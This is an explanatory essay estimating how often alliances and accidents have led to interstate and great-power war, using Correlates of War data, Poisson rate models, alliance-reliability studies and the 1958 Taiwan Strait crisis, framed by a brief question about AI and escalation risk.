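# How often alliances and accidents have led to war, and what the record says about escalation risk in the age of AI

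## What counts as a war, an alliance cause and an accident

Escalation is the growth of a dispute or an incident into fighting, or of a small war into a larger one. Alliances and accidents are two of the routes that scholars discuss most. Allies promise to fight for one another, so a quarrel between two states can draw in others. Accidents can also lead to escalation, as when a radar operator misreads a signal or a government misjudges what its rival will tolerate. Historians have argued about both routes for a century, mostly over the First World War. Small and Singer, in *Patterns in International Warfare, 1816-1965*, date the turn to systematic counting to the 1930s, when Quincy Wright and Lewis Richardson began to apply statistics to war. Small and Singer's project, the Correlates of War, produced the list of wars that researchers still frequently use.

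Armed forces now use AI systems to sort intelligence and suggest targets, and many people fear that fast machine errors could leave leaders too little time to stop a crisis. A similar fear existed in 1960, when the economist Thomas Schelling described a "widespread sensation that the machines are taking over" in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*.

### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often an event has happened per year, or per opportunity, in a stated set of past cases, called the reference class. Small and Singer counted 50 wars between states in the 150 years from 1816 to 1965. With that period as the reference class, the base rate is one war every three years, or 0.33 a year.

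The later Correlates of War list has 95 such wars in the 192 years from 1816 to 2007, or about one every two years. It differs from the earlier count partly because it includes wars after 1965 and partly because the project's coders split at least one older entry into three separate wars. The danger to any single state also depends on how many states there are. Small and Singer count 23 states in 1816 and 124 in 1965, so a rate of one war a year would mean a very different risk for each state in those two years.

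### Interstate war and great-power war

An interstate war is sustained fighting between states that causes at least 1,000 battle deaths. This threshold comes from the Correlates of War data, which cover wars between states, civil wars and several other types from 1816 onwards. Sarkees gives the detailed rules in *The COW Typology of War*. The deaths must fall within twelve months and are totalled across all the states in the war, so a very one-sided war can qualify. The total includes soldiers who die of wounds, or of disease in the war zone, but not civilians. A state is a participant if it loses 100 people or puts 1,000 troops into active combat.

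Coders count an interstate war as one war even when more states join it. The First World War, for example, is a single entry. A list of wars therefore doesn't show how often allies join in, so counting those cases requires checking the participants in each war.

Military Strategy Magazine's *How Sanguine Can We Be About Great Power War* objects that the threshold is arbitrary, because it counts a conflict with 1,000 deaths as a war but excludes one with 999. The objection is fair, especially because the death counts are estimates. Sarkees reports that one source may give two or three times as many deaths as another for the same war. When sources give only total casualties, she reports, the coders assume three soldiers were wounded for every one killed. A border clash between two nuclear powers that killed 900 soldiers would cause international alarm but would not be counted as a war in the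 data.

Errors in the coding are probably a bigger problem. Stam, Reiter and Horowitz (2014), in *A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007*, checked the 95 wars against the project's own criteria. More than 30 percent needed a correction to at least one key item: whether the war existed, who took part, who started it or how it ended. Counts of alliance wars and accidental wars depend heavily on who took part and who started the war, so they contain some error even before any disagreement about causes. The list, Correlates of War's *COW War Data, 1816 – 2007*, also ends well before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

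A great-power war is an interstate war with great powers on opposite sides. *Great Power Wars, 1495-1815* (Levy 1994), a dataset on earlier centuries, defines a great power as a state that has high military capability relative to others, can project force beyond its borders, plays a large part in international politics and is recognised by other states as a great power. Applying this definition takes judgement, and the date from which a state counts as a great power can determine whether a war qualifies. Small and Singer, who followed the consensus of historians, count the United States from 1899 and China from 1950. American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea from late 1950, so the Korean War is a great-power war on their list. It would not be one if China were counted only from its first nuclear test in 1964.

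These definitions let us ask how likely it is that at least one great-power war will begin in the ten years from December 2026. A war between the United States and China over Taiwan would count once it passed 1,000 battle deaths in twelve months. So would a war between Russia and NATO in which American, British or French forces fought. A proxy war, however bloody, would not count as long as the great powers' own troops did not fight each other, so Western arms deliveries to Ukraine do not make the war there a great-power war.

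### Alliances, entanglement and entrapment

Political scientists usually call two countries allies only if they have a military treaty, though in everyday speech an ally is any friendly country. *Alliances and War*, a textbook chapter by Williams on the statistics of conflict, gives the example of Israel and the United States, which people often describe as allies although they have no formal military treaty. The main dataset on such treaties is ATOP (Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions), which records the content of military alliance agreements signed by states between 1815 and 2018. Its coders distinguish five promises: to defend an ally, to join it in an attack, to stay neutral, not to attack each other, and to consult in a crisis.

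A defence pact is a written treaty promising military help if someone attacks an ally. Correlates of War's *Formal Alliances (v4.1)* ranks it as the highest level of military commitment. A researcher who counted non-aggression treaties, such as the German-Soviet pact of 1939, together with defence pacts such as NATO would learn very little about whether states fight for their allies.

Entanglement happens when a state enters a war because of an alliance and would not have fought for its own direct interests alone. Priebe, Rooney and colleagues (2021) reviewed the research for RAND, an American policy institute, in *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* They concluded that entanglement contributed to American involvement in the wars in Korea, Vietnam and Libya, but was not the only cause of that involvement in any of them. In these cases American leaders wanted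 to protect their country's reputation for keeping commitments, or had come to treat an ally's interests as their own.

Entrapment is the form of entanglement in which the ally took the risk because it counted on support. For example, a small state might seize a disputed island because it is confident that its protector will deal with the consequences. Alliances have helped draw the United States into war three times if all entanglement is counted, but Priebe and colleagues report that scholars have not identified any US war caused by entrapment. The usual candidate elsewhere is Germany's support for Austria-Hungary in 1914, though historians still dispute whether it qualifies.

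Both terms depend on a judgement about what would have happened without the alliance. An ally that fights might have done so for its own reasons even without the treaty, and nobody can rerun the war to check. An alliance might also make a war more or less likely to start, which is a separate effect from bringing another state into a war already under way.

### Accidents, misjudgements and first strikes

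An accidental war is one that breaks out without anyone deciding to go to war. For example, a faulty launcher might fire a missile and an automatic battery might fire back, leaving two armies in combat before either cabinet has met. Real examples are hard to find. Quackenbush (2023) notes in *The problem with accidental war* that modern research suggests the First World War, often cited as the prime example, began with deliberate choices. Schelling wrote that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." On this view, an accident can at most trigger a decision. Schelling thought this distinction was practical because governments can work on the decisions as well as on preventing the accidents.

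An inadvertent war results from deliberate acts by people who neither expected nor wanted those acts to cause war. Van Evera's MIT lecture notes, *The Anglo-French Seven Years' War, 1756-1763*, describe a possible case. In early 1755 Britain sent two battalions to push the French out of the Ohio Valley, expecting France not to respond. France sent six battalions, expecting Britain to let them through. A British admiral tried to intercept them at sea, and by May 1756 the two empires were at war. On this reading, each step was deliberate, but nobody was trying to start that war. Van Evera leaves open whether the war was inadvertent, since historians used to explain the same events as calculated aggression.

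Misperception is a false belief about another state's intentions, strength or likely response. For example, Robert Dinwiddie, the governor of Virginia, who had a financial stake in Ohio land, wrongly told London that the French were planning a general invasion of British North America. Misperception is a cause of war, not a type of war, and it can lead to a deliberate attack as easily as an inadvertent one. A government may deliberately start a long war that it wrongly expects to win quickly.

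In *Mistaken and Accidental Wars*, Kapitonenko (2026) proposes calling a decision for war mistaken only if it was a bad bet on the information reasonably available at the time. This avoids counting every war that went badly as an error. Kapitonenko also considers the distinction between accidental and deliberate war misleading, partly because leaders sometimes raise the risk of war on purpose to make the other side back down. If war follows, they stumbled into it by taking a risk they had chosen. Such a war is inadvertent if the leaders thought war unlikely, though two careful coders could easily differ on how unlikely.

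A preemptive war is one that a state starts because its leaders think an attack is hours or days away and want to strike first. Israel's air strikes on Egypt in June 1967 are the usual textbook example. A preventive war is one that a state starts because its leaders expect the balance of power to shift against them, usually over years. British leaders had a motive of this kind in the 1750s, when they thought Britain was better prepared than France but could see France building up its fleet.

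Schelling thought accidents lead to war by prompting preemptive strikes. A false alarm is dangerous mainly when a country could lose its missiles by waiting to check it. If the missiles can survive a surprise attack, the country's leaders can wait for better evidence, and the rival, knowing this, has less reason to hurry. If they can't, each side has to worry that it or its rival will strike out of fear. A war that began this way would involve an accident, a misperception and a preemptive strike. It could be counted under all three causes, so counts by cause can add up to more than the number of wars.

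A near miss is an incident that could have led to war or nuclear use but did not. CNAS's *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024) gives an example from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when Soviet troops shot down an American spy plane and American policymakers held off from retaliating. The record of near misses is prone to a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the known cases are not a fair sample of all cases. Governments keep some incidents secret, whereas historians find nearly every war. Dividing the number of wars by the number of known incidents therefore makes an incident look more likely to end in war than it is.

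### Five questions in one

"How often do alliances or accidents cause war?" can mean at least five things, and the answer depends heavily on which one is meant. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one century had 400 international crises, and 40 of them became interstate wars. In 10 of the 40 wars, an alliance brought in a state that would otherwise have stayed out. Across all 40 wars, the states at war had 50 allies whose treaties applied, and 30 of those allies joined. There were also 2,000 military incidents, such as collisions and false alarms, and 2 of them each set off a different one of the 40 wars.

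| Question | Count | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What share of wars had an alliance cause? | 10 of 40 wars | 25% |
| How many such wars were there per year? | 10 in 100 years | 0.1 |
| How likely was a crisis to become a war? | 40 of 400 crises | 10% |
| How likely was an ally to join? | 30 of 50 allies | 60% |
| How likely was an incident to escalate? | 2 of 2,000 incidents | 0.1% |

All five answers are correct, even though the highest percentage is 600 times the lowest. The 60 percent figure applies only once a war has begun, so it can't show that alliances start wars. The 25 percent figure depends on how many other wars there were. If diplomats had prevented 20 of the 30 wars without an alliance cause, it would have risen to 50 percent with no additional alliance wars.

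The number of wars to expect depends on how many incidents occur as well as the chance that each one leads to war. At 20 incidents a year, a 0.1 percent chance per incident gives 0.02 wars a year, or an average of one every fifty years. If incidents became twice as common and the chance per incident stayed the same, there would be one every twenty-five years.

The data are better for some of these questions than for others. The International Crisis Behavior Project's latest data describe 512 military-security crises between 1918 and 2021, but nobody has a complete register of false alarms.

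Answering the ten-year question about great powers requires a yearly rate, and the other four quantities are useful only for estimating or adjusting that rate. The adjustment for AI is an AI multiplier, the factor by which someone judges AI to raise or lower the rate of one route to war. In the invented century, a multiplier of 2 on the incident route would raise that route's rate from 0.02 to 0.04 wars a year. This would raise the rate of all wars by 5 percent, from 0.40 to 0.42.

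## The yearly rate of war between great powers

### From a list of wars to a probability

The meteorologist Lewis Richardson counted how many wars began in each year from 1500 to 1931. He found 299 in 432 years, or 0.69 a year. His yearly counts closely match a Poisson process, the standard model for events that happen at random but at a steady average rate.

| Wars begun in the year | Years in Richardson's count | Years expected under a Poisson process |
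|---|---|---|
| 0 | 223 | 216 |
| 1 | 142 | 150 |
| 2 | 48 | 52 |
| 3 | 15 | 12 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |

A Poisson process works like a daily lottery with a 1-in-530 chance that a war starts. The odds are the same every day, whatever happened before, so a war is never overdue and a long peace doesn't make the next year any safer. This produces an average of about 0.69 wars a year, but they are spread unevenly. Some years have three or four wars by chance alone, and some decades have very few.

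Wars can fit this model and still have causes. If many separate quarrels each have a small chance of turning into war, the timing of the outbreaks will look random overall, even though historians can explain each one.

If r is the yearly rate, the chance of no war in t years is e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. At Richardson's rate of 0.69, each year has a 50 percent chance of no new war, which gives the 216 quiet years in the table.

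Richardson's result has held up well. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tested it on the 95 interstate wars in the Correlates of War data and found that the gaps between their starting dates averaged 1.91 years and were consistent with a constant rate. *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (2023) assumes only that the rate was constant within each of five eras between 1815 and 2014, one of which begins in 1947. The onsets of conflict fit a Poisson process on this assumption too. Wars could therefore be random in time and still have become rarer after the Second World War.

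Great-power wars are much less common than interstate wars in general. Scholars' tallies for the centuries before 1900 average about two per century, or a 2 percent chance each year. At that rate, the chance of ten years without one is 0.98 to the tenth power, or 82 percent, so the chance of at least one is about 18 percent. This is slightly less than ten times 2 percent because some decades would have more than one war.

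If the chance of a great-power war were a constant 2 percent a year, the chance of none in the 77 years from 1945 to 2022 would be 0.98 to the power of 77, or 21 percent. A peace that long would be fairly lucky but not astonishing. This calculation doesn't count the Korean War as a great-power war. If it is counted, there was one such war in those years, and the chance of one or none at the same rate is 54 percent, so the low number of wars is not surprising.

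### Did the rate fall after 1945?

In 1986 the historian John Lewis Gaddis called the years since 1945 the "long peace". In 2011 the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that this peace was part of a centuries-long decline in violence. Pinker and others have offered reasons why the risk of war might really have fallen, including nuclear weapons, trade, democracy and the United Nations.

Not all of these reasons apply to great powers. Democracies very rarely fight one another, but the Soviet Union was not a democracy, so shared democracy can't explain why the Cold War never became a direct war. Trade makes war more expensive, but world trade was at a record high just before 1914. Nuclear deterrence is the most plausible explanation for peace between Washington and Moscow. But it doesn't guarantee peace, since India and Pakistan fought a small war in 1999 when both had nuclear weapons.

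Sceptics mainly argue that very large wars are so rare that several quiet decades prove little. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) collected 565 conflicts from the years 1 to 2015, each with more than 3,000 deaths. Conflicts that killed at least five million people came 93 years apart on average, and the gaps varied enormously. At that average, there is a roughly 50% chance of a gap of 60 years or more even if the risk has not changed. They also found no trend in the number of large conflicts since 1500. Taleb's later book, *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), repeats the conclusion that the risk has not been falling.

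Pinker and the economist Michael Spagat replied that Cirillo and Taleb had not directly compared the periods just before and just after the Second World War. They argued that without this comparison, failing to find a change is not evidence that there was none. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) describe this exchange in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* and report that Spagat and Stijn van Weezel later made the comparison and found a significant change for some, but not all, definitions of a large war.

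Clauset's test is the most informative of the sceptical ones because it shows how much evidence we would need to tell whether the risk of war has changed. He defined a large war as one in the top quarter by size, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Ten such wars began between 1914 and 1939, or one every 2.7 years, but only five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. Clauset then simulated many alternative histories, keeping the real starting dates but drawing each war's size at random from the sizes of all 95 wars in his data. Although the underlying risk never changed, 62 percent of these histories contained a stretch at least as quiet as the long peace.

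Clauset also estimated that the post-war pattern would have to last about another 100 years before it could be statistically distinguished from luck. The long peace therefore doesn't prove that the world is safer, but the lack of a statistically significant result is only weak evidence that it isn't, since the test needs a century and a half of relative calm to detect a change. Clauset accepts that the risk may have changed, and concludes only that the change can't have been dramatic.

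For great powers, even that conclusion is too strong. One interstate war every 1.91 years is about 52 per century, of which perhaps two are between great powers. If great-power war had become impossible in 1945, the number of interstate wars would have dropped by only about 4 percent, and the number of large wars by perhaps an eighth. In Clauset's data, large wars were half as frequent after 1939 as before, and his test couldn't distinguish even that larger drop from chance.

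Other researchers have looked for changepoints, the dates at which the statistical pattern of a series shifts. Fagan and colleagues estimated these dates from the Correlates of War data, including civil and colonial wars, and found one changepoint just before the First World War and another just after the Second. They consider this support for the long peace, but it could equally mean that the years from 1910 to 1950 were unusually violent and that the world then returned to something more normal. In an earlier analysis that allowed only one changepoint, the statistician Nils Lid Hjort placed it in 1965.

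*Pi-Change* (2026) presents a newer method that finds the same two main breaks but drops several weaker ones. The method assumes from the start that breaks are likely around the world wars, so its agreement with the earlier results only mildly confirms them. All of this work concerns how deadly wars are, and wars could have become less deadly after 1950 while starting just as often.

Results on the deadliness of war depend heavily on whether researchers divide deaths by world population. Van Weezel's *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) analysed 570 wars between 1816 and 2007. With raw death counts, the average probability that war had declined never rose above 37 percent. When he divided deaths by world population, the probability passed 66 percent, and 1947 was the most likely turning point.

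Clauset objects that population has grown so fast that dividing war deaths by it nearly always produces a decline. He writes that this amounts to assuming that doubling Canada's population would increase the violence of a war in Yemen. His objection is a good one if the question is whether states have become more peaceful, but deaths per head is the right measure for someone who wants to know their own chance of dying in a war. Neither total deaths nor deaths per head shows how often great-power wars begin.

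Counts of conflicts can also mislead, because they can rise when the number of countries does. *The Frequency of Wars* (Harrison and Wolf, 2011) found that the number of pairs of countries in a military dispute, including displays of force as well as fighting, grew by about 2 percent a year from 1870 to 2001. Over the same period, the number of possible pairs rose from about 1,000 to over 17,000 as empires broke up, and the rate per pair showed no lasting trend.

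The political scientist Bear Braumoeller counted only clashes in which both sides used force, and only between states that were close enough or powerful enough to fight. By this measure, the Cold War was more violent than any other period since 1800 except the world wars, and the rate fell only around the time the Cold War ended. But his baseline may be too low, because the few states on the Correlates of War list in 1816 were nearly all European, and Europe was unusually peaceful just after Napoleon. A count that included the rest of the world might well show a decline.

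These disputes about the denominator matter less for great powers, because there have never been more than a handful. Five great powers make ten pairs, and the break-up of empires in Africa and Asia added very few more pairs. The rate is hard to estimate because great powers have fought so few wars with each other.

### Estimating a rate from one war or none

If the risk may have changed in 1945, it makes sense to estimate it from the years since then. If Korea doesn't count, there were no great-power wars in the 81 years from late 1945 to late 2026. Such a war is still possible, so the yearly rate must be above zero, and dividing zero wars by 81 years gives too low an estimate.

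If the true rate were 3.7 percent a year, there would be only a 5 percent chance of 81 years without a war, so higher rates are implausible. Dividing three by the number of years without a war gives roughly this upper limit. The traditional estimate of 2 percent is well below it.

To get a single best estimate, statisticians start with a prior, a description of which rates seem plausible before anyone looks at the data. The Jeffreys prior is a common choice when there is little to go on. It favours low rates somewhat but excludes none, and it leads to the same answer whether one thinks in wars per year or per century. For a Poisson process it works out as adding half an event to the count:

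estimated yearly rate = (number of wars + 0.5) ÷ number of years

With no wars between great powers in 81 years, the estimate is 0.5 ÷ 81, or about 0.6 percent a year. Counting the Korean War as one raises the estimate to 1.5 ÷ 81, or about 1.9 percent, which is three times as high.

It is reasonable either to count Korea or to leave it out. Small and Singer include it because they date China's great-power status from 1950, but that is the year China entered the war. If China earned that status partly by holding off the United States in Korea, the war counts as a great-power war because of how it went. China also had no nuclear weapons then, so its willingness to fight may be weak evidence about the chance of war between two nuclear powers today.

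Leaving out the Korean War, however, looks too convenient. It was the only time since 1945 that the armies of two of today's leading powers fought a long war, and a similar war over Taiwan would count in the ten-year question. Any reason for excluding it should be one that would also have seemed good in 1951, during the war.

Both estimates are very uncertain. With Korea included, the 95 percent range runs from about 0.1 to 5.8 percent a year, or 1 to 44 percent over ten years. With Korea excluded, it runs from almost zero to 3.1 percent a year, or up to 27 percent over ten years. The ranges overlap so much that the data can't show which estimate is closer to the truth.

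Using only the years since 1945 discards a lot of earlier evidence because of a disputed break in the rate. A compromise is to keep both views and adjust the weight given to each as the evidence warrants. Suppose someone gives even odds that the rate is still 2 percent a year or that it fell in 1945 to 0.5 percent, a figure assumed here for illustration.

Whether the evidence favours a real decline depends on whether the Korean War counts as a great-power war. If it doesn't, there has been no great-power war since 1945, and that record is 3.4 times as likely under the lower rate as under the old one, which shifts the odds to about 77 to 23 in favour of a decline. If Korea counts, the record is 1.2 times as likely under the old rate, and the odds shift to 54 to 46 against a decline.

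| Basis of the estimate | Rate per year | Chance of at least one war in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Two wars per century, unchanged | 2% | 18% |
| 1945–2026, Korea counted | 1.9% | 17% |
| Even starting odds on a decline, Korea counted | mixed | 12% |
| Even starting odds on a decline, Korea not counted | mixed | 8% |
| 1945–2026, Korea not counted | 0.6% | 6% |

Coulson estimates in *Likelihood of Major War* that large-scale war breaks out more often than once every ninety years. That is a chance of at least 1.1 percent a year, or 11 percent over ten years, which is near the middle of the table. The comparison is rough because a large-scale war need not have great powers on both sides.

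A range of 6 to 18 percent for the next ten years therefore seems a reasonable starting point, before any adjustment for AI. The lower half of the range depends on either treating the Korean War as a different kind of war or believing that something, most likely nuclear deterrence, has permanently lowered the risk. Clauset warns that many of the things that promote peace can be reversed, as when alliances break up, trade ties weaken or democracies become autocracies. The post-war record may also make the risk look lower than it was, because a large enough nuclear war might have left nobody to compile it.

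### Why the size of wars matters too

A probability of war counts a conflict with 1,100 deaths and a world war equally. Richardson's other major finding was that the sizes of wars are heavy-tailed, meaning that most are fairly small and a few are far larger. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) puts the median interstate war since 1823 at 7,900 battle deaths. The Second World War had 16.6 million, about 2,100 times as many.

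Richardson described this pattern with a power law, in which the probability of a war with x deaths is proportional to x^(−α). Clauset estimates α at 1.53 for wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. At that value, about 30 percent of wars above any given size are also above ten times that size. If ten wars in a period pass 100,000 deaths, about three of them should pass a million and one should pass ten million.

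Wars can reach such different sizes because their yearly death tolls can multiply. Clauset and colleagues compared battle deaths in each year of a war with those in the year before. In most years the number stayed about the same, but each further year carried a 10 percent risk that deaths would roughly double and a 1 percent risk that they would grow tenfold or more. A war that starts with 10,000 deaths a year reaches 80,000 a year after doubling three times.

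In the team's data, very deadly civil wars tended to calm down, while large interstate wars were as likely to grow further as to shrink. The team suggests this may be because states can keep raising taxes and conscripting soldiers, and because wars between states can spread to allies. Its simulations of interstate wars produced too few large ones until it included escalation, which brought the sizes close to the historical record. The evidence for interstate wars is thin, however. Only 18 in the data lasted longer than a year, so the team based the pattern of escalation mostly on civil wars.

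Heavy tails matter because expected deaths equal the chance of a war multiplied by the average number of deaths if one occurs, and a few giant wars account for most of that average. Suppose, as an invented example, that the chance of a great-power war in ten years is 10 percent. Such a war has a 90 percent chance of killing 100,000 people and a 10 percent chance of escalating and killing 20 million. Expected deaths are then 209,000, and 96 percent of them come from the case in which the war escalates. Halving the chance of war would reduce expected deaths to about 105,000. Halving the chance that a war escalates would reduce them to about 110,000, even though just as many wars would start.

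The average death toll of past wars is probably too low an estimate for a future war, because a short record is likely to miss the very largest wars. Cirillo and Taleb estimate that the true average for conflicts with more than 25,000 deaths is at least 1.6 times the average in their data. They limit a war's deaths to the world's population. Without such a limit, a simple power law with Clauset's exponent would give an infinite average, which is impossible.

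How much to trust the curve for the largest wars is a matter of judgement. Clauset calculates that if the rate and sizes of wars follow Richardson's pattern, there is a 43 percent chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War in any 100 years. But he fitted the power law to only 51 wars, and other heavy-tailed curves that predict fewer giant wars can fit such a small sample about as well. The curve also doesn't account for who is fighting. Nuclear powers could kill far more people than any past belligerents, which gives them stronger reasons to stop early.

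## How often allies join a war that has begun

The First World War began as a war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia and became a great-power war as other states joined. A war today could grow the same way if a great power attacked a state that another great power had promised to defend. The chance of this depends partly on how often states keep such promises. Published estimates range from 23 to 75 percent, mostly because researchers have counted different things.

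### Estimates from 1980 to 2025

The main studies all start from a list of wars. For each war, the researchers look up the alliances of the states that fought and check what their allies did. Each pairing of a war with an alliance counts as one test, so a war that involves five alliances appears five times in the data.

Two of the first statistical studies appeared in 1980, one by Alan Sabrosky and the other by Randolph Siverson and Joel King. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm 2023), a review for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, reports that Sabrosky judged states to have honoured their alliances in 27 percent of tests, and Siverson and King in 23 percent. Both studies measured only whether a state joined its ally's war, whatever the treaty required. A state that had promised only to consult its ally, or to stay neutral, therefore counted as unreliable if it did not fight.

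*Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell, 2000) checked what each treaty required. Many treaties apply only to a named enemy or a particular region, and some don't oblige anyone to fight. Measured against these terms, states kept their promises 74.5 percent of the time. *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018) used the same approach but extended the data to 2003, and the figure fell to 50 percent. For defence pacts alone, it was 41 percent.

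The newest estimate is higher still. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025), in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, conclude that states honoured about two-thirds of the alliances that wars triggered over two hundred years.

| Study | Period | What the study counted | Share honoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabrosky | 1816–1965 | All types of alliance | 27% |
| Siverson and King | 1815–1965 | All types of alliance | 23% |
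| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1944 | Promises that applied to the war | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | Promises that applied to the war | 50% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | Defence pacts only | 41% |
| Chiba and colleagues | About 200 years | Alliances that a war called on | About 67% |

### Why the estimates differ

The 74.5 percent reported by Leeds and colleagues includes states that kept a promise of neutrality by staying out of the war, so it is too high as an estimate of the chance that an ally will fight. The 41 percent for defence pacts is more useful here, because under the study's coding rules a state can honour a defence pact only by fighting.

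How often states honoured their pacts varied even more by period. Storm counts 59 tests in Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data before 1945 and 43 from 1945 to 2003. In the later period, states honoured only 14 percent of the pacts, or about six. If they honoured 41 percent of all 102, they must have honoured about 36 of the 59 earlier ones, or 61 percent.

The list of cases suggests that the fall from 61 to 14 percent reflects a few groups of related cases more than a collapse in good faith. The Arab League appears seven times, and the coders judged that its members broke their promise each time. Three more failures come from the Bizerte crisis of 1961, a clash between France and Tunisia in which France's former colonies south of the Sahara did not fight for France. Another three come from 1956, when the Soviet Union invaded Hungary, its own ally. These three groups make up about a third of the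 broken promises since 1945, and they are weak evidence of whether the United States would fight for Japan. Chiba and colleagues also find lower reliability after 1945, especially for alliances with many members, and attribute the low figure for those alliances to a few closely related cases.

With so few tests, small coding decisions also affect the rate. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann treat the pact between Australia, New Zealand and the United States as broken in the Korean War. Storm points out that a later version of the war data lists New Zealand as a participant, so by Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's own rules the pact should count as honoured. That correction would raise the rate since 1945 from 14 to 16 percent.

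### The Taiwan Strait in 1958

By this coding, the United States broke every defence promise that a war tested between 1945 and 2003. Storm examines one of those cases, the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, in detail.

After losing the Chinese civil war in 1949, the Nationalist government moved to Taiwan but kept several small islands just off the mainland coast. By 1958 it had stationed a third of its forces on these islands. Under its 1954 treaty with the United States, each side would "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes" if the other was attacked in the western Pacific. The treaty didn't specify how or how soon. In 1955 Congress had authorised President Eisenhower to defend the offshore islands if he thought this necessary to defend Taiwan.

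On 23 August 1958 mainland China began shelling the islands. It fired almost 475,000 rounds at the Kinmen group in about six weeks, killing 489 soldiers and temporarily cutting off the islands' supplies. The United States sent Taiwan air-to-air missiles and heavy guns, including three howitzers that could fire nuclear shells. It assembled a fleet with five aircraft carriers, and its warships escorted Taiwanese supply convoys through international waters, under orders not to fire unless provoked. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff thought that defending Kinmen would eventually require nuclear weapons.

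American and Chinese forces came closest to combat on 24 August. Chinese torpedo boats were attacking a Taiwanese landing ship when the American destroyer *Hopewell* came to its aid, and the boats left without firing at the destroyer. On 6 October China declared a ceasefire on condition that the United States end its escorts. It later resumed the shelling, but only on odd-numbered days.

Berkemeier and Fuhrmann code the treaty as violated because American forces never fought. Storm objects that American help seems to have deterred further attacks and kept Taiwan secure, which was the treaty's purpose. A measure based only on fighting does not distinguish this help from abandonment.

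Storm's objection is convincing on whether Taiwan could rely on the United States. The strict coding is better for estimating how often wars widen, since the United States and China did not fight. But the case is not evidence that Washington was unwilling to fight, because the same president might have honoured the same treaty by going to war if the torpedo boats had fired on the *Hopewell*. Escorts and missiles were enough in 1958 but might not be against an invasion.

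### Alliances that nobody attacks

Wars test only a minority of alliances. Storm calculates that 53 percent of the defence pacts in force between 1816 and 1944 were tested at least once, compared with 19 percent of those in force between 1945 and 2003. NATO is not among the tested pacts. It has invoked its mutual-defence clause only once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the data exclude that case because the attackers were not a state.

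Looking only at wars that have begun could bias the results, since an attacker will usually avoid a victim whose allies seem certain to fight. The data leave out the alliances that deter best, and the remaining ones are probably weaker than average. Most alliances could therefore be reliable even if few of the allies in the data kept their promises.

Democracies' reputation as reliable allies may come from a similar selection effect. In *Why Democracies Aren’t More Reliable Alliance Partners*, Nieman and Gibler (2023) argue that reliability depends on a state's geopolitical situation and its opportunities to back out, rather than on its political system. They explain that alliances in peaceful regions are less likely to be tested, so their members have fewer chances to break them. Democracies tend to be in such regions.

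The selection effect matters less when forecasting what allies will do once a war has begun. Past attackers chose victims whose allies looked unreliable, and future attackers will probably do the same. Alliances tested in past wars are therefore about the right reference class for a planned attack.

The rates at which allies joined past wars are a worse guide to a war that starts by accident than to one that starts with a planned attack. If a collision at sea or a false alarm leads to fighting, nobody has chosen an opponent with a weak alliance, and the war may involve a pact that no government would have challenged on purpose. Allies should therefore be more likely to join after an accident than after a planned attack, but there are too few clear cases of accidental war to check this.

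### Why large wars nearly always involve allies

Vasquez and Rundlett (2016), in *Alliances as a Necessary Condition of Multiparty Wars*, started with wars that had already grown and looked for earlier alliances among the participants. They call alliances a "virtual necessary condition" for wars with three or more states, meaning that such wars almost never happen without them.

Peace Science Digest's *Are Alliances a Prerequisite for Multiparty War?* reports that alliances came before 91 percent of the 35 wars with three or more states and 58 percent of the 55 wars between two states. It also reports that 95 percent of participants in the First World War, and all participants in the Second, had earlier alliances.

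These percentages can be turned back into approximate numbers of wars:

| | Three or more states | Two states | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier alliance | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| No earlier alliance | 3 | 23 | 26 |

Half of the wars with an earlier alliance had three or more participants, compared with 3 of the 26 wars without one (12 percent). Alliances are associated with larger wars, but they may not cause the whole difference, because states that expect a large war have good reason to look for allies. The table also leaves out every crisis that an alliance kept from becoming a war, so it can't show whether alliances make the world more dangerous overall.

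The 91 percent also does not mean that most alliances lead to large wars. Storm counts 178 defence pacts in force at some point between 1945 and 2003, and states fought as promised in only about six tests. Even if each of those six had produced a separate large war, only 3 percent of the pacts would have led to one. Before 1945 there were 104 pacts and about 36 kept promises, so the same calculation gives at most 35 percent. The true figure must be lower, because several of those promises could belong to the same war.

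For comparison, nearly all house fires happen in houses with electricity, but very few such houses burn down in any year.

### The chance that a great power joins

Great powers also join wars when no treaty obliges them to. The United States and China both entered the Korean War without a defence pact with the side they fought for, so a study that only checks whether states honoured their alliances would miss how that war widened.

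In *Which Wars Spread?*, Shirkey estimated how likely outside states were to join wars between 1816 and 2008, whether or not they had an ally in the war. A great power that bordered the conflict and had no pact with either side had about a 33 percent chance of joining before 1945 and a 7 percent chance afterwards. The second figure may be too low for great powers. Shirkey explains that each state's chance of joining fell mainly because there were many more states, not because fewer states joined each war. Most of the new states were small and had little ability to join distant wars, so the fall doesn't show that great powers had become more cautious.

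The best evidence on how often great powers with a pact join an ally's war comes from a handful of cases. Storm's list for the years after 1945 includes about four wars in which a great power owed help to a smaller ally under attack, excluding those in which it was pledged to both sides or was itself the attacker. Britain fought for Malaysia in its conflict with Indonesia from 1963 to 1966. No great power fought for its ally in the other three, which were the two Taiwan Strait crises and the 1971 war between India and Pakistan.

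| Reference class | Chance of joining |
|---|---|
| Defence pacts, 1816–1944 | 61% |
| Defence pacts, 1945–2003 | 14% |
| Great power with an attacked ally, after 1945 | 1 of 4 |
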